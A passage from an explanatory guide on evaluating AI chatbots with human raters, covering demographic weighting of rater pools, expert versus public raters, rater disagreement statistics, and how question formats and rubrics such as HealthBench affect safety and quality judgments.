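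HUMAINE also shows a limit of asking the public about safety. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on "trust, ethics and safety", but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Most conversations were requests for information on topics participants had chosen, and few of these would lead a model to behave unsafely. A tie can mean that both models were safe or that the participant couldn't tell. Recruiting a more diverse pool wouldn't solve this. The health team would have to show patients answers that might differ in safety, instead of waiting for safety to come up in conversation.

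All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for studies like this one and so benefits if evaluators believe they need representative samples. They have published their data, so others can check the analysis. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is no longer much use to a buyer, and the age gap may be larger or smaller for current models. The researchers didn't analyse sex, education or income, so any of these could matter more than age, which was the most important of the three characteristics they compared.

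### How groups can differ when membership predicts little

Other researchers have found that demographics are a very weak predictor of how someone will rate a text. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built a dataset called POPQUORN with raters who matched the US population in age, sex and race. In one task, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Women's ratings were 0.022 points lower than men's, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.287). In another task, 506 people rated the politeness of work emails. Women's ratings were 0.042 points lower, which was significant but too small to matter in most evaluations.

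Pei and Jurgens did find larger differences by race and age. Black raters scored the Reddit comments 0.29 points higher for offensiveness than White raters did, and raters aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest raters did. However, the analysis treats the 50 ratings from each person as independent, so a few unusual people can make a group look different. The results for age suggest that this may have happened, since raters in their late fifties scored the same as the youngest and those over 65 only 0.12 points higher. The same flaw means that the difference between men and women is less certain than the p-value implies, although a large one remains unlikely. Black raters also gave the emails higher scores for politeness, so part of the difference may come from a habit of choosing higher numbers. (Prolific supported this study too.)

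Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that raters' characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings across ten sets of ratings. They explained 2.9% for the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN and 1.4% for the politeness ratings. The highest figure came from a dataset that recorded people's attitudes and behaviour as well as their demographics. For comparison, such characteristics explained 72% of the variation in Americans' choice of president in a 2012 survey.

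Hu and Collier's method adds up separate effects, so it would miss a combination such as the one Homan and colleagues found for East Asian women. In Homan and colleagues' models, known characteristics account for 28% to 30% of the variation, but this includes differences between the batches of conversations, and their raters came from two countries.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual people's ratings in five datasets, including POPQUORN and part of DICES. When the training data included other ratings by the same people, giving the model their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, while giving it an identification number for each person improved them much more. For people who were not in the training data, demographics made practically no difference.

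Demographics had helped the model predict raters it had already seen mainly when someone's combination of characteristics was unique in the dataset. If only one rater is a Black man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him, and the model can learn his habits without learning anything about older Black men in general. All the raters were American, and one small model's failure to learn a pattern doesn't prove that none exists. Orlikowski and colleagues add that demographic effects seem to be strongest when a text concerns the rater's own group. That would fit the reply about the lynching tree and the finding by Weidinger and colleagues that in-group raters saw more hate speech.

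These results are compatible with large differences between group averages. Suppose that younger patients call 20% of a chatbot's answers unsafe, older patients call 40% unsafe, and there are equally many of each. If the team has to guess how one patient will rate one answer, the best guess is "safe" whatever the patient's age. That guess will be right 80% of the time for younger patients and 60% of the time for older ones.

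The share of the variation that age explains is also small. If w is the proportion of older patients, d is the difference between the groups and p is the overall rate of "unsafe" verdicts, then:

share explained = w(1 − w)d² / p(1 − p)

With w = 0.5, d = 0.2 and p = 0.3, this gives 0.01 / 0.21, or about 5%, in the middle of Hu and Collier's range. Yet a gap of 20 percentage points would matter in any safety evaluation. Age predicts an individual verdict so badly because the verdict depends mostly on the answer and on the patient's personal habits. Averaging over many patients and answers cancels out most of that individual variation, but not the difference between the groups.

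The makeup of a rater pool therefore matters, even though demographics predict too little to guess one person's ratings. Because they predict so little, one or two members also can't represent a group. The estimates in the longer paper by Homan and colleagues imply that, among White men of average age, a fairly lenient rater (one standard deviation below the mean) would call 2% of typical conversations unsafe and a fairly strict one 29%. If a pool has only one older rater, the result for "older people" mostly reflects that person's habits.

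### Weighting the pool to match the patients

Now suppose the health team recruits from a panel on which 80% of the raters are young. They call 20% of chatbot A's answers unsafe, as before, and the older raters call 40% unsafe. The pool's overall rate is:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%

But the health service has equal numbers of younger and older patients, so the rate for its patients is:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

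Recruiting thousands more people from the same panel would only make the team surer of the 24%. It can instead recruit equal numbers from each age group, or it can weight the ratings it already has. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. A younger rater gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and an older rater gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Multiplying each group's contribution by its weight gives:

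0.8 × 0.625 × 20% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 40% = 30%

Weighting makes the result less precise, because the result then depends heavily on a few people. With 100 raters, 20 of them older, the weighted average is about as stable as one from 64 equally weighted raters, by the same formula used for Anthropic's crowdworkers. Recruiting the right mix from the start avoids this loss of precision.

As with the strict pharmacists, a pass mark is more sensitive to the mix of raters than a comparison is. If the limit is 25% unsafe answers, A passes before weighting and fails after it, but weighting can reverse the order of two chatbots only when the groups disagree about it:

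| Chatbot | Younger raters | Older raters | Panel, 80% young | Patients, 50% young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 24% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 26% | 27.5% |

Here A looks safer to the panel, but B looks safer to a balanced group of patients. If the older raters had called 45% of B's answers unsafe, A would look safer with any mix of ages. So the team should first compare the chatbots within each group. If every group ranks them the same way, changing each group's share of the panel can't reverse the order. The comparison needs enough people in each group, because a handful of older raters might rank the chatbots wrongly by chance.

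The team also has to decide which characteristics to balance. For answers about medicines, age and experience of long-term illness are more plausible choices than political affiliation. For answers about abortion or vaccination, political affiliation may matter more. A small pilot can help the team choose, but it will probably miss modest differences.

### What weighting cannot repair

If the pool has no raters over 75, there are no ratings from that age group to weight. The team could give extra weight to raters aged 60 to 74, but that would assume patients over 75 judge answers the same way. Everyone in the study by Davani and colleagues reported good English, so weighting their data couldn't show how Egyptians or Brazilians without good English would judge the same comments in translation. The health team has the same problem with patients who can't read the panel's instructions.

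Weights can also balance each characteristic but miss a combination of them. Suppose half the pool is older and a fifth is Asian, as in the population, but all the Asian raters are young. The team then learns nothing from the pool about older Asian patients. Petrova and colleagues adjust for age, ethnicity and politics separately, so they assume in their population ranking that age has the same effect in every ethnic and political group. Homan and colleagues' results for East Asian women are a reason to check such assumptions when there are enough raters to do so.

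A harder problem is that people who join a panel may differ from others in the same group. Suppose only half of the older patients would join one. Those who would join call 40% of A's answers unsafe, while the rest, who are warier of chatbots, would call 60% unsafe. The true rate is then 50% for older patients and 35% for all patients, but weighting still gives 30%.

Weighting can even make the result worse. If the older patients who avoid panels are trusting and would call only 10% of the answers unsafe, the true rate is 25% for older patients and 22.5% overall. The unweighted figure of 24% is then closer to the truth than the weighted 30%, because weighting gives more influence to older raters who are unlike most older patients. The team can't detect this from the panel's data, however large the panel is. It could ask 50 older patients in waiting rooms to rate some of the same answers and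 compare their ratings with those of the panel's older members. A large gap would suggest that the panel's older members are unusual, although people in waiting rooms aren't typical of all patients either.

Quality checks can create a similar problem, since an honest rater with unusual views can look careless. When raters disagreed with the others unusually often, Homan and colleagues checked their answers by hand before removing anyone. If a team removes such raters automatically, the remaining members of a small group will be those who agree most with the majority, and their weighted answers will stand in for those of the whole group.

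Finally, weighting can't correct a mistake that all the groups make, such as overlooking the missing ibuprofen warning. For the 350 conversations in the second part of DICES, Aroyo and colleagues compared the public raters' majority verdict with a safety specialist's label that five other specialists had checked. The two differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the specialist saw a danger, and in 4% only the public did. The specialists also write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have applied a stricter standard as well as noticing dangers that the public missed.

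## Using experts as evaluators

Since specialists noticed dangers that the public had missed, the health team might decide to hire pharmacists and stop asking patients. Whether this makes its results less subjective depends on the question. "Can ibuprofen raise blood pressure?" has an answer that anyone can look up, and pharmacists are more likely to know it. "May a chatbot explain how to come off an antidepressant without sending the user to a doctor first?" is a question about good practice. Pharmacists can estimate the risks better than patients can, but even pharmacists who agree about the risks may disagree about whether they are acceptable. On such questions, using experts replaces the public's opinions with those of a profession, or of one person if there is only one expert.

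### Questions with a checkable answer

Even when a question has a right answer, the expert who writes the answer key can get it wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists, who also supplied the solutions. The best AI agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access, solved 49 of them. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the organisers asked the specialists about these cases, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case. Two problems also left a convention open, so more than one number was correct. The organisers noticed this only after the final runs, and their answer key now accepts the conventions the agents used.

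Such faults are common in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six of them, with each problem checked by someone who works in its subfield. Of 308 errors, the auditors traced 194 to a faulty question or answer key, 95 to the grading program and only 19 to the AI model. They found faults in 86 of 202 questions (43%) in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. A question in another benchmark asked for an energy without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two answers differ by a factor of four. A specialist who always uses the same convention can easily overlook the omission.

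The true share of faulty questions may be higher. For Humanity's Last Exam and three of the other benchmarks, the auditors saw only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong in every attempt. If the model gave the same wrong answer as the answer key, the auditors never saw the question. Choosing questions by one model's failures can also favour that model. After Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points. With 116 questions left, the increase could be due to chance, but a fairer audit would also have covered the questions that Fable 5 got wrong.

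To avoid such problems, a team can have two experts work out each answer separately before either sees a chatbot's reply. It can also apply its criteria to the experts' own work. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) did the latter for 33 tasks whose contributors had supplied a paper or manuscript as a reference. Many of these references got full marks, but at least two failed a criterion that was supposed to be essential, and another scored only 50%. A paper may fail because it answers a slightly different question from the task, so a low score doesn't prove that the criteria are wrong, but the organisers can use it to decide which ones to reread.

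### What professionals notice

When evaluators have to judge quality, as with a translation, there is no single correct answer, but professionals can still see faults that other people miss. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same translations of news articles on the same scale from 0 to 6. Some of the translations were by humans and others by machines. These are some of the average scores for translations from Chinese into English:

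| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Human B | 5.03 | 4.29 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 | 4.03 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 | 3.98 |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 | 3.89 |

The professionals rated both human translations clearly above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked a machine translation first. Some of the crowd's ranking is due to chance. Each crowd average comes from 2,000 ratings, so if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 0.04. But chance probably doesn't explain why the crowd missed a 0.3-point gap between Human B and THUNLP.

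The crowd workers also seem to have been biased. One of the human translations into German was a deliberately free paraphrase. The professionals ranked it above all the machine translations, but the crowd workers ranked two of them above it. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check against the original.

The professionals agreed much more about whole systems than about single passages. A separate group of six professionals marked every error in the translations instead of giving an overall score. Their ranking of the ten German translations matched the first group's except that two adjacent translations were swapped, but the correlation between the two groups' scores for individual passages was only about 0.5. Professionals also differed in severity. Among those who marked errors in the translations from Chinese, the strictest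 gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per passage and the most lenient 3.50, although they did not all rate the same articles.

Machine translation has improved greatly since then, so expertise probably matters more for judging it. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warned that the research supporting the use of crowd workers was based on older, weaker systems. A non-specialist can spot a garbled sentence but may well miss a wrong legal term in a fluent one.

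Professionals disagree more when they judge a whole piece of work. For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experts compare documents, spreadsheets and other work by AI models with the work of human professionals, without telling them which was which. The tasks came from 44 occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had a winner and each side won equally often, experts who guessed would agree 50% of the time, so the kappa would be only 0.42. (The experts could also declare a tie, so this is just a rough guide.)

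Some of this disagreement probably comes from experts having different ideas of good work. Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the seven models, and experts rated its work at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did so on accuracy. An accountant who cares only about the figures might therefore have preferred GPT-5.

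### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Mental health advice is difficult for experts to evaluate because psychiatrists disagree about good practice even with human patients. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. They collected replies to each message from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, 360 in total. Three certified psychiatrists then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The rubric described each point on each scale, and the psychiatrists had spent 90 minutes practising with it and discussing their differences.

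They still agreed very little. The ICC for a single rater was between 0.087 and 0.295, depending on the factor, when values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Suicide was one of the topics that divided them most. For replies about suicidal thoughts, their ratings were on average 0.60 points away from the mean of the three, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. That is roughly the difference between ratings of 3, 4 and 5 and ratings of 4, 4 and 5. (Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics, but by their own figures replies about hallucinations were just as divisive as those about suicide.)

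In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different approaches. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores on average. Rater B cared most about whether the user would feel understood and go on to seek help. Rater C, who gave the lowest scores on average, stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see.

The raters disagreed most clearly about boundaries, meaning how well the chatbot explained its limits and when it advised seeing a professional. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, because hardly any reminded the user that the reply came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

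Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, worse than chance. A constant difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative alpha, so the value alone doesn't establish Jafari and colleagues' claim that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither rated any reply above another.

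Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied coherent but incompatible philosophies. The interviews support this, but the rubric probably caused some of the disagreement. A reply scores 2 for boundaries if it has no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits none of the five descriptions, so Rater C could reasonably give it a 2 and Rater A a 4. Scoring the disclaimer and the overstepping separately would show how much disagreement remains.

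Jafari and colleagues may also have misread Rater C's harm scores. Rater C gave the highest scores on both harm factors, which they take to mean that this rater saw the most harm. But in their rubric, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm". If Rater C followed the rubric, this psychiatrist was the strictest about boundaries and empathy but the least worried about harm.

### Whether more raters would help

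Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor a larger pool of raters can resolve such disagreement. Whether they are right depends on what it means to resolve it. If the aim is a stable average, more raters do help. When k raters from the same population each rate every reply, the reliability of their average is:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

For boundaries, the single-rater ICC of 0.087 gives 0.22 for the average of three raters, which matches the published figure. The formula also gives the number of psychiatrists needed to reach 0.75, which counts as excellent on the scale that Jafari and colleagues use:

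| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 9 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |

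Few teams can afford 32 psychiatrists, but eight is realistic for some projects. These numbers are very rough because they assume that other psychiatrists disagree as much as these three did, and another three might have agreed much better or even worse.

More raters can't settle whether a chatbot must always say that it isn't a professional, and Jafari and colleagues are right in this case. Ratings from a hundred psychiatrists could show that 40% of the profession wants the reminder, but the health service would still have to decide whether to require it.

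A sample of three also can't show that the psychiatrists' approaches caused their ratings. Only one psychiatrist took each approach, so Rater C's scores may reflect an emphasis on culture or just personal habits. To find out which, researchers would need several psychiatrists for each approach, to see whether those with the same approach give similar ratings. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how consistent each one was. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say others need to replicate it with more experts.

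The ICC falls when replies are similar in quality, because raters have less real variation to agree about. So a low ICC doesn't mean psychiatrists can't tell a dangerous reply from a safe one, either. The three psychiatrists' average harm scores were all between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, so most of the replies were probably fairly safe.

### When a comparison is more stable than the scores

Jafari and colleagues report how much the psychiatrists disagreed about each chatbot, but not how each one ranked the chatbots, so the psychiatrists might have agreed about which was best. Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) do report each rater's comparison in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*. They tested an AI system built on GPT-5 against 17 practising audiologists. For each of 58 cases, the AI and one of the audiologists separately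 questioned the same simulated patient by text, then gave a diagnosis and a plan. Four audiologists acted as raters, though some had also carried out consultations for the human side. Two of the four scored each transcript on 21 items without knowing who had produced it, and none rated their own work.

The ICC for a single rater's overall score was only moderate, at 0.57. Yet the AI scored higher than the human in all 58 cases, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale. The same rater scored both consultations for a case in 115 pairs, and the AI's score was higher in 107 of these, equal in three and lower in five. All four raters gave the AI higher scores on average.

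These results are compatible because, as with the strict pharmacists, a rater's strictness cancels out when the same person scores both sides. The gap between the two sides was also large compared with the raters' other disagreements. But the raters differed in more than strictness, since one put the AI ahead by an average of 0.64 points and another by 2.34.

The gap between the AI's and the humans' scores also made the raters' agreement look higher. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, this gap accounts for about 60% of the variation in the transcripts' scores. The raters may have agreed much less about which of two AI consultations was better, and a developer would need that comparison to choose between two versions of the system.

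Li and colleagues used a leave-one-rater-out check, repeating the analysis without each rater in turn, to see whether their results depended on one person. The AI's average lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points, but the difference between languages did depend on one rater. The AI led by 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, which suggests that it was especially good in Chinese or that the Chinese-speaking audiologists did worse. However, the rater who favoured the AI most had scored only Chinese transcripts. Without that rater, the Chinese lead fell to about 1.3 points, which roughly halved the difference between the languages. The data can't show whether this rater was unusually harsh on the human audiologists or noticed things that the others missed.

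The check also can't detect a bias that all the raters share. During development, a program scored the AI's practice consultations on the same 21 items the raters later used, and the AI learned 19 rules from the feedback. The human audiologists never saw the items. The AI's largest lead was on things like giving the patient a written plan, which a good audiologist might not think to type out for a simulated patient. The raters' agreement is therefore strong evidence that the AI did better by these criteria in simulated cases, but weaker evidence that it would do better with real patients.

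### Choosing experts and testing their influence

The health team should first check that its experts know the subject. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of experience in the occupation, an interview, training and a quiz. Expertise can be narrow. A pharmacist who works with adults may not be the right person to judge an answer about a baby's dose. Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of one benchmark's 70 problems, partly because they lacked specialists in the right subfields.

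Screening experts for competence doesn't ensure that they bring a range of approaches, so the team has to look for that range separately. A retail pharmacist mostly meets people who take ibuprofen without trouble, while a hospital pharmacist meets those whose kidneys it has damaged. The two may know the same facts but disagree about how much a missing kidney warning matters.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their approach before they start rating. A label such as "safety-first" is too vague to predict many ratings, so the team could ask about specific rules, such as whether a chatbot must say that it isn't a doctor or may name a dose. Asking before the experts see any answers makes it harder for them to adjust a principle to fit a verdict. If they disagree about a rule, the health service can choose one version for everyone to apply, or keep the verdicts under each version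 separate. Experts can also help write the rules, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test of health advice. Each approach needs at least two experts, or the team will struggle, as Jafari and colleagues did, to separate the effect of an approach from that of the person using it.

Every expert should rate both chatbots' answers to the same questions. Freitag and colleagues found that having the same raters judge matching passages made comparisons between translation systems more accurate. It also makes the leave-one-rater-out check easy to interpret. Suppose three pharmacists mark these shares of the answers as unsafe:

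| Pharmacist | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 12% | 16% |
| Ben | 14% | 17% |
| Carla | 30% | 12% |
| Average of all three | 18.7% | 15% |
| Average without Carla | 13% | 16.5% |

B looks safer on average, but A looks safer when Carla's ratings are left out. Leaving out Anna's or Ben's ratings doesn't change the order. If several experts share an approach, the team should also recalculate the average without the whole group, because removing only one of them may change very little.

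The team should read the answers that only Carla marked as unsafe before deciding whether to drop her ratings. If A named doses that are dangerous for people with kidney disease and the others overlooked this, she is right and they should correct their marks. If she fails every answer that names a dose, the team has to decide whether it wants that rule, and should report both rankings until it does.

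## Writing the questions, rubrics and scales

If Carla, one of the pharmacists rating a chatbot's answers, fails every answer that names a dose, the question may be at fault. The team asked the pharmacists whether each answer was safe without defining "safe". It could have told them whether the chatbot was allowed to name a dose.

### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instructions. Descriptive instructions ask for each rater's own view, so disagreement may just reflect different opinions. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to apply a written rule, so disagreement means someone misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive instructions, while a company that enforces a content policy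 needs prescriptive ones. They argue that most dataset creators never choose between the two, and end up with labels that neither capture a range of views nor apply one view consistently.

In an experiment to show the difference, 60 people were randomly divided into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
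|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

(Fleiss' kappa extends the idea behind Cohen's kappa to more than two raters.) The more formal question did not raise agreement by itself. People given only a short definition agreed as little as people giving their own opinion, and the two groups disagreed about much the same posts. Agreement rose only when people had detailed guidelines. A team that asks whether an answer "meets our safety policy" without spelling out the policy is probably still collecting opinions.

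The higher agreement doesn't show that the guidelines were right. The health team could tell its raters to fail every answer that names a dose, or to fail every answer that recommends a drug without naming a dose. Raters would agree closely under either rule, since anyone can see whether an answer contains a dose, but the two rules would often lead to opposite verdicts. To choose between them, the team needs evidence about what patients do with each kind of answer. Still, other people can read a written rule and object to it, which they can't do with a standard that only Carla knows.

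Even when the definitions stay the same, the layout of the questions can change the result. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Raters chose hate speech 26.8% of the time when both options were tick boxes on one screen, and 33.5% of the time when they went through all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language. Raters also found more tweets offensive when they judged offensiveness in the first pass (59.0%) than in the second (54.4%), perhaps because they were tired by the second. The health team can protect its comparison of A and B by using one layout for both, but another team's rate could differ by several points just because its screen is arranged differently.

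### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

In an overall rating, the rater scores one answer on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for safety. The score should show how good the answer is on its own, so the team can compare it with a pass mark. But raters may use the scale differently, so an answer that gets a 3 from one rater may get a 4 from another.

The usual remedy is to describe the points on the scale. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried this with professional translators who scored translations from 0 to 100. The researchers limited the scores to steps of 5, described five ranges, clarified the guidelines and added a tutorial. A score of 65 to 80, for example, means that the translation needs only light proofreading. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but the ranking of the translation systems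 became no more stable. Because the changes were made together, we can't tell which one helped. Descriptions also don't guarantee agreement, since the three psychiatrists who disagreed so much about mental health advice had a rubric that described every point.

In a comparison, the rater sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. A strict rater and a lenient rater can easily make the same choice. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting, both by comparing them and by rating them from 1 to 5. The experts' rankings were more similar with comparisons (0.795, where 1 means identical) than with ratings (0.697). The experts made 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the analysis used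 equal numbers of each.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference in law. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality. Practising attorneys compared some of the answers in pairs and scored others with detailed rubrics that experts had written for each task. The ranking from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from the rubric scores. The comparisons also took less than half the time. Because the rubrics were far more precise than the comparisons, this result is evidence against the idea that precise questions always measure better.

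The 0.908 correlation comes from combining about 50 comparisons per task, and single comparisons were much less accurate. The answer that was supposed to be better won 66.9% of them, compared with 54.2% under the rubric; chance would give 50%. Nagl (2026) adds in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal writing, that the three levels differed in every aspect of quality at once and that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric may be better at detecting that.

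A team can't use comparisons alone to judge how good or safe an answer is, because the better of two dangerous answers is still dangerous. Zhao and colleagues had to use some of their experts' ratings to place the ranked paintings on a scale. A choice alone also doesn't show why the rater made it, and a rater who prefers chatbot A may simply like its tone. Raters also learn little from comparing two answers if they can't see a relevant difference, which may explain some of HUMAINE's many ties on trust and safety.

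A team that is unsure whether to ask raters for ratings or direct choices can try both on the same pairs of answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) checks whether the two formats agree by converting each pair of ratings into the choice it implies and comparing that with the choice raters made directly. If the two often conflict, the team should find out why before relying on either format.

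### Checking criteria and marking errors

A rater can also answer several narrow yes-or-no questions about each output. The score is the share of criteria the output meets, often weighted by importance. Nagl cites a German mock law exam where the spread between graders' marks was 5.25 points without a scoring scheme and 2.94 points with one. He also finds that raters agree more on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales, but warns that coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. If a team turns a five-point scale into "3 or more" and "less than 3", a rater who gave a 3 now counts as agreeing with one who gave a 5, although neither has changed their mind.

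A grader using a rubric can also miss serious faults. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, examiners failed three AI-written legal judgments for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A language model given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis scored the same judgments at 85 to 90. A human grader might have noticed the errors, but the criteria evidently didn't give them enough weight.

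Long lists of criteria may demand more than a good answer contains. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 2,500 medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. The cases were hard, since the researchers had dropped those on which AI models scored above 50%, but doctors also leave out things a patient doesn't need to hear. In *WHBench* (2026), a test of advice on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while typical AI answers had 200 to 500. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a rubric without penalties tends to reward length.

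The fourth format asks raters to highlight each error and say how serious it is. The score is usually the sum of the penalties for those errors. The highlights let other people check exactly what a rater objected to, but raters overlook errors, including ones they marked in another output. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, measured this by having the same professional translators judge the same translations both one at a time and side by side. When two systems had made the same error, translators who saw one translation at a time marked the same words in both only 27% of the time for Chinese into English and 45% for English into German. When they saw the two translations side by side, this rose to 68% and 79%.

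Agreement about which translation was better also rose, though it stayed low (the figures are Krippendorff's alpha):

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which makes agreement harder. The translators also did the one-at-a-time marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so some of the improvement may come from experience. For nine of the ten pairs of systems, all three formats gave the same winner, and in the tenth the conflicting result was not statistically significant. If a team only wants to know which system is better, it can save about a third of the cost by asking translators to choose between outputs instead of marking errors.

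Showing several outputs together can change their scores. When Zouhar and colleagues showed raters three translations at once instead of one, the raters worked faster and disagreed less, but they marked fewer errors and gave every system a higher average score. The human translation moved from fifth place to third, and its score rose from 75.5 to 81.3, enough to turn a fail into a pass if the pass mark were 80.

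### A rubric for health advice

The health team needs to know whether each chatbot is safe enough to buy, not just which is safer, because both could be dangerous. This makes yes-or-no criteria a natural choice, and OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known example in medicine. It has 5,000 conversations, most of them written by language models. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote criteria for the replies. Zheng and colleagues report 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

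Each criterion describes something a reply should or shouldn't do and carries between −10 and +10 points. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is:

score = points for all the criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a conversation has three positive criteria worth 8, 7 and 5 points, and a harmful behavior worth −6. A reply that meets the first and third criteria but also does the harmful thing scores (8 + 5 − 6) / 20 = 35%. Points for good features can therefore offset the penalty for a harmful one.

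OpenAI also had physicians judge whether replies met a set of 34 criteria that several physicians had endorsed. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because 77% of all the judgments were "met", chance alone would produce disagreement on only 35.4%, so kappa is about 0.36. Physicians still disagreed a lot even though the questions were narrow and written by physicians.

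Differences in how strict or lenient physicians were in general explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, and the criterion explained another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to inconsistent judgment of particular cases, but that overstates the inconsistency, because that figure also includes real differences in whether replies met a criterion.

They found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When only the medicine itself was uncertain, physicians split on 13.4%. A team may therefore reduce disagreement by giving raters a complete scenario, including the patient's age, conditions and medications, but nobody tested this by adding the missing details. Some of the difference may also come from the criteria, because physicians disagreed most about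 those on whether a reply asked for more information, and these probably come up more often when information is missing.

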